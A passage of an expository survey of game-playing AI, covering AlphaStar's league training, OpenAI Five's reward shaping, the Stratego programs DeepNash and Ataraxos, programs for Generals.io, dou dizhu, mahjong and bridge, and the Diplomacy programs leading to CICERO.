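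- The three main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. If they won less than 20% of the time, they spent half their games on earlier and easier versions. They joined the league after beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then restarted from the imitation network.
- The six league exploiters trained against all past players, to find strategies that nobody in the league could handle. Each time they added a copy to the league, they had a 25% chance of restarting from the imitation network.

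Main agents played more often against past players that usually beat them. If an agent beats an opponent with probability x, the probability of playing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p controls how strongly the agent's games concentrate on the hardest opponents. For example, if an agent beats 99 past players 95% of the time but beats one specialist only 10% of the time, it would play the specialist in 1% of its games under fictitious play, 15% with p = 1, and 77% with p = 2.

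The exploiters are similar to PSRO's best responses, but PSRO computes a meta-strategy from a payoff table, while each kind of learner in the league chooses opponents by its own fixed rule. An exploiter doesn't have to be good at the whole game, because a narrow trick is useful if the main agents learn to stop it.

The league's 12 learners used 384 of Google's machine-learning chips, 32 each, for 44 days. Each learner trained on 16,000 simultaneous matches. The finished program needed only one high-end consumer graphics card to play.

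### Which parts mattered?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts on one map, with both sides playing Protoss and with much less training than the full league. In the table's ratings, a program that never acts scores 0, the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418 and its "elite" opponent scores 603.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
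| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With a penalty for straying from the imitation network | 1,400 |
| With strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Human data made by far the largest difference, and without it the program was worse than the very easy opponent. The two kinds of exploiter together added 284 points, which on this scale means winning about two games in three against the version without them.

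Another test compared ways of choosing opponents when training without exploiters. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for an equal mix of self-play and prioritised past opponents. The ratings did not reflect how much more plain self-play forgot how to beat past opponents. On average over training, it won only 46% of games against its worst past opponent, compared with 71% for the mix. Ordinary fictitious play forgot less than plain self-play, but its rating was only 1,143 because it wasted many games on opponents it already beat.

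### Professional matches and the public ladder

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), in two series of five. The matches used one map, and both sides played Protoss, which was not Wünsch's usual race. The program could see everything within its units' sight at once, without moving a camera, and it faced looser limits on its actions than the later version. Another early version that had to use a camera then lost a game to Komincz.

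In the 2019 tests, AlphaStar played all three races through a camera view. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, though each could count as up to three in the game's own statistics. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it saw and waited an average of 370 milliseconds between observations.

AlphaStar played anonymously on the official European ladder, against opponents who had agreed to join the experiment but weren't told when they were facing it. The table shows its results after 44 days of league training.

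| Race | Rating | Wins in 30 games | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were in Grandmaster, the ladder's top league, but this was not superhuman play. Wünsch's rating was about 6,336, which under the ladder's formula would make him a 54% favourite against the Protoss version and an 81% favourite against the Zerg one. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who could study it and play it repeatedly. Komincz said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

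### Did AlphaStar win through speed and precision?

A program may win through faster control instead of better strategy. This concern is strong for the December 2018 matches, because the limits were looser and the version with a camera lost. It is weaker for the ladder games. AlphaStar averaged 183 to 211 effective actions per minute there, depending on its race, slightly more than the 165 to 205 for humans, but its fastest bursts were slower. The top 0.1% of its readings began at 487 to 655 actions per minute, compared with 671 to 1,259 for humans.

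DeepMind's tests of the action limit also suggest that speed mattered little. Halving the limit only lowered the rating from 1,540 to 1,536, and doubling it lowered the rating to 1,411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a program with more actions may focus its training on perfecting small battles at the expense of varied strategies. However, these ratings come from games against other programs, and speed might matter more against humans.

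Counting actions also doesn't measure precision. A computer can carry out a different action exactly at every step, and AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map. It aimed more accurately than humans at places outside its camera view, but less accurately within it. Wünsch judged that its control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", though he advised DeepMind and co-wrote the paper. The ladder results are good evidence that AlphaStar played very well under roughly human limits, but they can't show how much of its success came from strategy and how much from execution.

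### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. Games last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times a game, and each hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions on average.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five learned entirely through self-play, without imitating human games. It used a standard policy-gradient method, a type that Rudolph and colleagues later tested for exploitability. A copy of the same network, which had about 159 million parameters, controlled each of the five heroes.

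The program played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, so that it wouldn't lose the ability to beat them. Each older version had a score that determined how often the program played it. The score fell whenever the current program won, so versions that had become easy to beat appeared less and less often.

### Shaped rewards and team spirit

Winning is a poor training signal on its own because thousands of actions might have contributed to it. The developers therefore also rewarded intermediate achievements. Each hero earned 5 points when its team won, 4.5 when the team destroyed a tower near the enemy base, and 6 when it destroyed an enemy barracks. A hero lost 1 point for dying. The developers subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward to keep the game zero-sum.

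Because heroes become much more powerful as a game goes on, the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 1.3 points. In a smaller experiment with no intermediate rewards, the program still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but far more slowly.

The developers also had to decide how far the heroes should share rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is m, the hero receives

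(1 − τ)ρ + τm,

where τ is called the team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 5 points and the others earn nothing, so m = 1. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 3.8 points and each teammate 0.3. With τ at 1, each of them receives 1.

Sharing all rewards encourages teamwork but makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped. In tests of early training, a team spirit of 0 worked best at first, and 0.5 did better once the heroes had some skill. The main training run therefore raised team spirit gradually from 0.3 to 1.

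### The cost of ten months of training

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. By its match against the world champions, updating the network had taken 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, equal to a machine performing 10^15 operations a second for 770 days. Those updates accounted for about 30% of the cost of the training run, because the program also needed graphics chips to choose actions and up to 172,800 processor cores to run the games.

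Over the ten months, the developers changed the network, its inputs and the version of Dota 2 more than 20 times. Instead of starting again each time, they used a method they called "surgery" to transfer what the old network had learned to the new one. They later trained another program, Rerun, from scratch in the final setup. Training Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation, and it beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Berner and colleagues conclude that surgery saved a great deal of time but left the program weaker than one trained from scratch.

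### Matches against professionals and the public

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules handled some decisions, including which items to buy and which abilities to improve first. The program reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human's 250. It also saw all the available information at once, while humans have to click around the map to find it.

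In August 2018, the program lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team, and then both of its games at The International, Dota 2's annual championship. Between October 2018 and February 2019, it won all ten games against three other professional teams. On April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0, in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes. The twelve straight wins are much stronger evidence of its skill than the two against OG alone, since an evenly matched program would win both of those a quarter of the time. However, the program kept changing, and some of the games used preset teams of heroes.

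The restrictions also helped the program before the games began. Teams take turns choosing heroes, and OpenAI Five had calculated its chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams from the 17 heroes. In the first game against OG, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% at the start of hero selection to 65.1% after OG's first choice. Professionals had little experience with such a small pool. The restriction may not have been essential, since a pool of 80 heroes slowed early training by only about 20%. But the developers never tested a full-strength program without it.

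From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the program. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of its wins, the humans abandoned the game, sometimes before it properly began. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games, so some must have beaten OpenAI Five more than once. As with KataGo, a very high win rate doesn't rule out weaknesses that a determined opponent could exploit repeatedly.

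### What each program needed

| | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Training opponents | League of main agents, exploiters and past versions | Itself (80%) and its past versions (20%) |
| Human games | 971,000 for imitation, and guidance throughout training | None for learning to play |
| Rewards | Winning, and following human strategies | Winning, and many hand-chosen achievements |
| Hand-written decisions | None | Items, order of abilities, item deliveries |
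| Limits on the game | Full game, on four maps | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed |
| Strongest evidence | Above 99.8% of ranked players | Beat the world champions 2–0 |

Both programs needed human knowledge, which AlphaStar learned from recorded games and OpenAI Five's developers put into rewards and rules. OpenAI Five's success shows that a league isn't always necessary, and a program for Generals.io, a simpler strategy game covered in the next section, also trained without a population. But nobody has trained programs with and without a league on the same game at this scale. StarCraft II may have more strategies that beat one another in cycles, or OpenAI Five may have avoided some of them because its hero pool was small and its training games used random teams.

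### Where the programs stand today

OpenAI shut OpenAI Five down on April 22, 2019, the day after the public games ended, and Rerun's published results cover only games against other programs. The ladder games of 2019 remain AlphaStar's main record against humans. DeepMind released the replays and pseudocode, so anyone can study how it played, but rebuilding it would require a similar training league. Both games have changed through regular updates. OpenAI Five had to adapt to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played OG, and AlphaStar played on only four of the ladder's seven maps because the others had been replaced after its training.

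*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) later tested language models against the game's built-in computer opponents. This is a much lower standard than the ladder, since AlphaStar's Protoss network beat the elite built-in opponent in 96% of games after training only by imitation.

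## How were Stratego, bridge, mahjong and other hidden-information games tackled?

Stratego is a turn-based board game, so a program can't win through fast reactions, and it hides far more information than poker does. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10-by-10 board. These are soldiers of ten ranks, from the Spy up to the Marshal, plus a Flag and six Bombs, which can't move. The players then take turns moving one piece. Both can see where every piece stands, but neither knows what the other's pieces are until a battle reveals them. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board, or both do if their ranks are equal. One exception is that the Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy attacks. A player usually wins by capturing the opponent's Flag.

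### Why poker methods fail in Stratego

The poker programs keep a probability for each of the 1,326 hands a player might hold. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 10^33 ways to arrange one side's pieces in Stratego, so no program can store a probability for each. Obscuro lists every possible position in Fog of War chess, but a Stratego program can't do this for most of a game.

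Stratego games are also long, often lasting hundreds of moves. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put the size of the game tree at 10^535, compared with 10^164 for no-limit hold'em. A poker hand has only four betting rounds, and a program can solve each one separately when play reaches it. Stratego has no such breaks, and a piece hidden at the start may decide the game 200 moves later.

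Long games also cause trouble for versions of CFR that divide each sampled result by the probability of the moves that led to it. If a game has 200 moves and the program chose each with probability one half, it multiplies the result by 2^200, or about 10^60.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, uses neither search nor an explicit estimate of the opponent's pieces. Perolat and colleagues changed the learning rule so that self-play converges instead of cycling. Their method, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps.

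The first step changes the payoffs. Each player has a reference strategy and pays a penalty for departing from it. If Ann takes action a and Bob takes action b, Ann's new payoff is

r(a, b) − η log(π_A(a)/ρ_A(a)) + η log(π_B(b)/ρ_B(b)).

Here r is the ordinary payoff, π is a player's current strategy, ρ is the reference strategy and η sets the strength of the penalty. Ann is penalized for choosing an action more often than her reference strategy does, and Bob's penalty is added to her payoff, so the game stays zero-sum.

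In the second step, both players learn in the changed game. The probability of an action grows in proportion to how much better it does than the player's average:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × (Q(a) − average Q),

where Q(a) is the action's average payoff. With the ordinary payoffs, this rule makes the players chase each other endlessly. With the penalties, their strategies spiral in towards a single fixed point. Perolat and colleagues measure the distance to that point with a function that shrinks exponentially.

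The penalties change the game, so the fixed point is not an equilibrium of the original. The third step therefore makes the fixed point the new reference strategy, and the process repeats. For small games played in a single simultaneous move, the fixed points provably approach a Nash equilibrium.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and Ann wins a point if they match and loses one if they don't. In equilibrium both choose at random. They start from a very poor reference, in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time, and set η to 0.2. The first row of the table gives their result, and the other rows continue the calculation.

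| Round | Ann's reference (heads) | Bob's reference (heads) | Ann's fixed point (heads) | Bob's fixed point (heads) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 90% | 26% | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% | 48% | 50% |
| 4 | 48% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

At the first fixed point, Bob chooses heads only 26% of the time, so Ann earns about 0.95 more from tails than from heads in the ordinary game. But she already chooses tails about a hundred times as often as her reference does, and the penalty for this exactly cancels the gain. Once the reference moves, the penalty no longer offsets that gain. A larger η makes each round converge faster and more steadily, but it also keeps the fixed point closer to the reference, so the players may need more rounds.

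In Stratego, a neural network represents the strategy. It takes in the program's own pieces, what each enemy piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. Training can't run each round to its fixed point, so after a set number of learning steps it gradually moves on to the next reference strategy.

DeepNash's network gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones. Over 200 turns, a player with a one-in-a-thousand chance of blundering on each turn would blunder in nearly one game in five. The developers therefore trained the network further to remove very unlikely moves, and added rules that filter out obvious mistakes during play.

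The proof doesn't cover a neural network that learns from sampled games, and nobody can compute a best response in a game as large as Stratego. Perolat and colleagues say that DeepNash converges to an approximate equilibrium, but the evidence for this is how well it plays.

### DeepNash against programs and people

DeepNash won at least 97.1% of its games against each of eight earlier Stratego programs. It played 800 games against each of six programs and 30 against each of the other two, which the developers couldn't run automatically. These opponents were weak, since earlier Stratego programs had barely reached amateur level.

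In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked Stratego games against people on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42. Its rating of 1799 put it third for the year, behind players rated 1868 and 1831. It also ranked third on the site's all-time list.

DeepNash learned to value information as well as pieces. In one Gravon game, it had lost two more high-ranking pieces than its opponent, but the opponent had revealed their strongest pieces while DeepNash had revealed almost none of its own. The network estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and DeepNash won. In another game, it could have captured a medium-ranked piece with its second-strongest piece but didn't, probably because the capture would have revealed the stronger piece.

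Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival program, argue that the Gravon result is weak evidence of how DeepNash compares with the best humans. Most strong players had left the site by 2022, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program whose strategy never changed, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. Results from the 2023 Stratego World Championship support this criticism. DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9 in demonstration play there, and lost to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it. Perolat and colleagues' own description, "human expert level", fits the evidence better than "superhuman".

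### How Ataraxos learns

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learns Stratego from scratch by playing itself. Their paper first appeared in November 2025 as *Superhuman AI for Stratego*, and *Nature* published it in October 2026 under a new title.

A setup network places the 40 pieces one square at a time, and a separate move network plays from there. The two learn together, since the setups supply the starting positions for the move network's games, and the results of those games show which setups work. Replacing the learned setups with random ones made the program much weaker. Random setups are bad in themselves, and training on them also led the move network to expect bad setups from its opponents.

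DeepNash and Ataraxos both stop self-play from cycling by penalizing departures from a reference strategy. DeepNash updates the reference during training and keeps the penalty's strength fixed. For its move network, Ataraxos uses a fixed reference, called the magnet, which picks a random piece and moves it at random. The penalty starts strong, which keeps the network's play varied. By the end of about 42,000 rounds of training, it is roughly 25 times weaker and hardly distorts the strategy.

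A second penalty limits how far the strategy can move in one update. The combination is called magnetic mirror descent, and its exact form is

new(a) ∝ [exp(q(a)) × magnet(a)^α × current(a)^β]^(1/(α + β)),

where q(a) is the estimated value of move a, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The constants α and β set the strength of the pull towards the magnet and towards the current strategy.

Suppose a player has two moves, A and B, and currently plays A 90% of the time. The magnet gives both moves equal probability, and B is worth 0.05 more than A, or about 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning. With α at 0.002 and β at 0.02, the update raises the probability of B from 10% to 57%. Without the pull towards the current strategy, the same difference would make the player choose B every time, which an opponent could exploit.

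Sokota and colleagues' main finding was that updates should shrink along with the penalty. Large updates help early on, when the strong penalty keeps them under control, but if they continue after the penalty has weakened, the strategies start to swing again. The program stayed underdeveloped if the penalty weakened too slowly. If it weakened too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its play soon lost variety, which stopped it from learning and often made it easy to exploit.

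They also saved computing time by training the move network only on the quarter of moves that had turned out much better or much worse than expected. This made each round about 2.5 times faster. It also made the program stronger for the same number of games, though they can't fully explain why.

### Search as one more learning step

Ataraxos samples plausible setups for the opponent's pieces instead of listing all the possible ones. After the main training, the researchers trained a third network, the belief network, on the program's games against itself to predict the hidden pieces. This network predicts the pieces one at a time, each based on its earlier predictions, so it won't give the opponent two Marshals.

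Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible positions from the belief network. It tries every legal move in each position, lets the move network play both sides for the next 39 moves, and estimates who is winning. It plays out about 1,000 lines, so with 25 legal moves it would consider about 40 possible positions. The average result for each move becomes q in the formula above. The program applies the update once, for this decision only, and picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

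This is the same kind of update the program makes in training, but with much better estimates for one position. The search doesn't build a tree of everything both players might know, which is the part of poker search that fails in Stratego. But because it imitates a single learning step, extra computing time helps less and less. It also judges moves as if the opponent played like Ataraxos, and human opponents don't.

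The table shows ratings from the researchers' tests, in which programs played each other. A program rated 123 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 67%.

| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search, as used against humans | 2,218 |
| Looking 10 moves ahead instead of 40 | 2,189 |
| Hidden pieces guessed as if the opponent had played at random | 2,148 |
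| No pull towards the move network's strategy | 1,733 |

Without the pull towards the move network's strategy, the program played far worse with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues say it then learned to exploit quirks of its own move network that other opponents don't share.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion from the Netherlands who has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The games took place online over three weeks so that Niemeijer could rest and study between them. He knew that the program would not adapt to him. He received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

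If we ignore the draws, an evenly matched player would win at least 15 of 16 games about once in 4,000 attempts. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games weren't independent because Niemeijer could change his approach. That should have helped him, so the result is strong evidence that Ataraxos was better than the best human under these conditions. In August 2025, visitors to the World Championship played 40 more games against it and won two.

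Three weeks may still have been too short to find a weakness like KataGo's. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, so others can train an adversary against Ataraxos. That isn't possible for DeepNash. When Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips for two to three months | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for a week, and 4 for four days |
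| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Search during play | None | About 1.3 seconds a move |
| Results at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The estimate for DeepNash relies on one developer's memory of how long training took, and the figures for both programs cover only the final training run. But these details can't explain a gap of several hundred times. Newer chips and a very fast simulator account for part of it, and Ataraxos also needed only about one thirtieth as many games.

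Players noticed that Ataraxos set up aggressively, with strong pieces near the front, and moved in ways that gave away little about which piece was which. It also kept its Scouts, which can cross the board in one move, much longer than people do. When behind, it stalled and harassed the opponent in ways that some players consider rude.

The same approach worked in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. Before the belief network was ready, the program played 50 games without search against each of three two-time world champions. It won all three series, though it beat Niemeijer narrowly, with 26 wins to 21 and 3 draws. With search, it won a second series against him by 31 to 14 with 5 draws.

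### Generals.io

Generals.io is a simple online strategy game that shares some features with StarCraft II. Each player starts with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Players build up armies by capturing land and win by capturing the other general. They see only their own cells and the ones next to them, although a scoreboard shows each player's land and troop totals. Both players move at the same time, twice a second.

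Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used this game to test how much of the machinery behind AlphaStar and OpenAI Five a program needs. Their program trained only against its current version, with no league, older opponents or human games, and its reward depended only on winning or losing. It used a standard policy-gradient method with a bonus for randomness and trained for seven days on four GPUs.

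Training had to start with the two generals close together, because a program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general and would have had nothing to learn from at first. The generals started 2 to 6 steps apart, and the distance grew to 17 to 28 steps as the program improved.

The version that played humans used a running average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. After the early rounds, the averaged network beat the latest one in every test, by a mean of 65 rating points. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains ways of handling certain opponents that the latest network has forgotten because it no longer faces them, but they have no proof and leave open when averaging works. AlphaStar's league was built to prevent the same kind of forgetting.

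The program played on the public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. Against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, it won 189 games and lost 67, which leaves little doubt that it is the stronger player. Its record against shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, was much closer at 32 wins and 18 losses. An evenly matched player would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

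Some of the advantage may come from execution rather than strategy. Neither side can make more than two moves a second, so the program can't win by acting faster, but a human has to choose a good move every half second without making mistakes. However, the developers found signs that the network infers hidden information. After the players have met but before the enemy general comes into view, one part of the network focuses on the right area of the map on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing.

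According to *Reinforcement learning*, a project page from Charles University in Prague, an earlier Generals.io network trained first to copy human players learned to do nothing, because waiting was the most common move in their games. The developers had to remove idle games and weaker players from the data, which left 16,320 games. The 2026 program avoided this problem, but it doesn't show whether StarCraft II needs a league, since Generals.io has one kind of unit and far fewer possible strategies. Straka and colleagues also tested only the two-player version, although the game has team and free-for-all modes.

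### Dou dizhu

Dou dizhu is one of the most popular card games in China. One player, the landlord, gets a larger hand and plays alone against two peasants. The first player to run out of cards wins for their side. The peasants share a goal but can't see each other's cards, so each has to judge from the other's play whether to help or take the lead.

DouZero, which Daochen Zha and colleagues published in 2021, learned DouDizhu through self-play. Its successor, PerfectDou, used knowledge of all the cards during training but not in actual play. Sokota and colleagues then applied the Ataraxos method to the game. Over 10,000 deals, with the programs swapping sides on each, their version beat PerfectDou by 0.199 points a game and DouZero by 0.350. The standard errors were about 0.015, far smaller than either margin.

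In the tests, the same program always controlled both peasants, so the results don't measure how well it cooperates with a human partner. The researchers also assigned the roles, whereas in ordinary play the players bid to be landlord after seeing their cards. And they compared the programs only with each other, so the results can't establish that any of them is better than the best humans.

### Mahjong

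In mahjong, four players each hold 13 hidden tiles and take turns drawing and discarding, so the hidden information changes on every turn. With four players, self-play offers no guarantee of doing well against unfamiliar opponents. Luck also matters a great deal. A match consists of several hands, so a player who is ahead may do best to win a low-scoring hand quickly or avoid losing points.

The best-known mahjong program is Microsoft's Suphx, which plays the Japanese form of the game and was described by Junjie Li and colleagues in 2020. Suphx first learned to imitate strong human players and then improved through self-play. At the start of self-play it could see the hidden tiles, which made learning easier, and its developers gradually took this information away. They also trained a network to predict the result of the whole match, so that the program wouldn't chase points in a hand when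 it should protect a lead.

Suphx ranked above almost all rated players on Tenhou, a Japanese mahjong site, and Tencent's LuckyJ later reached a higher rating there. Like AlphaStar's ladder results, both systems' results come from games against whoever was online rather than a long series against the best professionals.

### Bridge

In bridge, two pairs of partners play against each other, and each player holds 13 cards. The pairs first bid in an auction for how many tricks they will try to win and which suit, if any, will be trumps. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, then plays both of that pair's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table. The other pair defends.

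In 2022, NooK, a program from the French company NukkAI, beat world champions at bridge, but only at playing the declarer's cards. The match had no bidding, as Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* notes. A declarer controls 26 of the 52 cards and has nobody to communicate with, so the task is mostly to work out where the other cards are and plan the play. That is difficult, but it doesn't involve communication between partners, which is what most distinguishes bridge from other card games.

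Bridge partners can't see each other's cards, so they describe their hands through a small set of bids with agreed meanings, such as a strong hand or a lack of cards in one suit. Defenders do the same with the cards they play. Two copies of a program could invent such a code through self-play, as programs do in Hanabi, but a human partner wouldn't understand it. The rules also entitle opponents to know what a pair's bids mean, so a program would have to explain its code to people, which a network that has only learned which bids win can't do by itself. As of October 2026, no program had beaten the best human pairs at the full game.

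## How did CICERO negotiate and win at Diplomacy?

Meta's CICERO was the first program to play Diplomacy at a human level while negotiating with the other players. Its planning method came from earlier programs for no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages. They communicate only through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance.

Many games between experienced players end in a draw. For the programs in this section, researchers scored draws by making each player's score proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. Three survivors with 16, 12 and 6 centres would score 59%, 33% and 8%. A player who reaches 18 centres scores 100%. Seven equally good players would average one seventh, or 14.3%, which is the score a program has to beat.

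### Self-play without human games

By 2020, several no-press programs had learned from records of human games. SearchBot, the program in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020), started from networks trained on those records and improved on the networks' play by searching one turn ahead. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) combined reinforcement learning with fictitious play and left open how a program could signal its intentions through its orders.

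In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tried training a program, DORA, without any human games. DORA had to choose from more than 10^20 possible moves per turn, because a player may command up to 17 units with an average of 26 legal orders each. One neural network therefore proposes a short list of moves for each player, and another estimates the value of the positions that follow. Regret matching then finds an approximate equilibrium among the listed moves. To find good moves that the first network misses, DORA changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in its best candidates and adds a changed move to the list if it does better. Both networks then learn from the results.

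DORA was very strong in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could first practise against it as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, which is considered the harder side. Like KataGo, it was also exploitable. A program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games.

The seven-player game went differently. The table shows the average score of one program at a table with six copies of another.

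| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| DORA's method, starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA's method, starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among programs that had learned from humans, but any outsider at a table of DORAs did terribly, including a DORA from another training run. As in Hanabi, the problem was incompatible conventions, because a support order works only if it exactly matches the ally's attack. The version that started from human games did far better among human-like programs, which suggested keeping the program close to human play during both training and games.

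### piKL: a penalty for unlikely moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, did this with an algorithm called piKL. It starts with an anchor policy, a network's prediction of how often humans would choose each move in the current position. A player then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a)).

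Here Q(a) is the expected score from move a, and τ(a) is the anchor's probability for it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the player copies the anchor and grows as the two policies move apart. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose a player has three possible moves. Humans usually choose the first, the second is slightly better, and the third is a blunder they make one time in ten. The last three columns give the probabilities piKL would assign to each move with different values of λ.

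| Move | Humans choose it | Expected score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 0.15 | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Better | 20% | 0.18 | 27% | 85% | 100% |
| Blunder | 10% | 0.05 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

With λ at 0.1, the player behaves much like a human but blunders less often. With λ at 0.01, it usually picks the better move. The difference comes from the penalty for always choosing that move, which is λ × log(1/0.2), or about 1.6λ. At λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.16, far more than the move gains over copying humans, who average 0.146. At λ = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.016, which leaves 0.164, still above the human average.

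In a real game, each player's expected scores depend on what everyone else does. piKL therefore works in rounds, in which each player responds to the others' earlier choices under the same kind of penalty. This produces a prediction of all seven players' moves that reflects both human habits and self-interest. DeepNash and Ataraxos also penalise departures from a reference strategy, but they do so to stop self-play from cycling. piKL uses human play as the reference, mainly so that the agent is a partner humans can work with.

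### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the no-press program Diplodocus on this idea in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They replaced the single λ with a range of values, as if some players followed human habits closely and others calculated carefully. Diplodocus predicts the others' moves using the whole range but chooses its own with a very low λ, because the others don't know what kind of player it is. It also plans this way throughout self-play, so its estimates of positions assume fairly human play to follow.

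In the first turn, however, Diplodocus uses higher values of λ, so that its openings are varied and resemble those of humans.

The researchers tested four programs against 62 people in 200 games, each with one program and six humans. Players had five minutes a turn and knew that every game included a program, but not which player it was. The researchers paid them by the hour so nobody had a financial reason to collude. The table shows some of the results, with standard errors. The ranks come from ratings that adjust for opponents' strength and for which country each player had.

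| Player | Games | Average score | Rank among 43 with at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Highest-rated human | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

"High" and "Low" refer to the values of λ in training. BRBot learned a best response to a network that imitates humans. That approach can go wrong because it relies on opponents blundering as often as the imitation network does.

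Bakhtin and colleagues say the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot was clearer in tests against a mixed population of programs, where both versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All of them picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", and another called it "very weak". One complaint about Diplodocus-High was that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined it.

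### Teaching a language model to follow a plan

CICERO adds conversation to this kind of planning. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, trained it on 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy.net, of which 40,408 included messages, about 12.9 million in total. They fine-tuned a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, pretrained on internet text, to predict the next message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's rating. During play, CICERO always sets the sender's rating to the maximum so that the model imitates better players.

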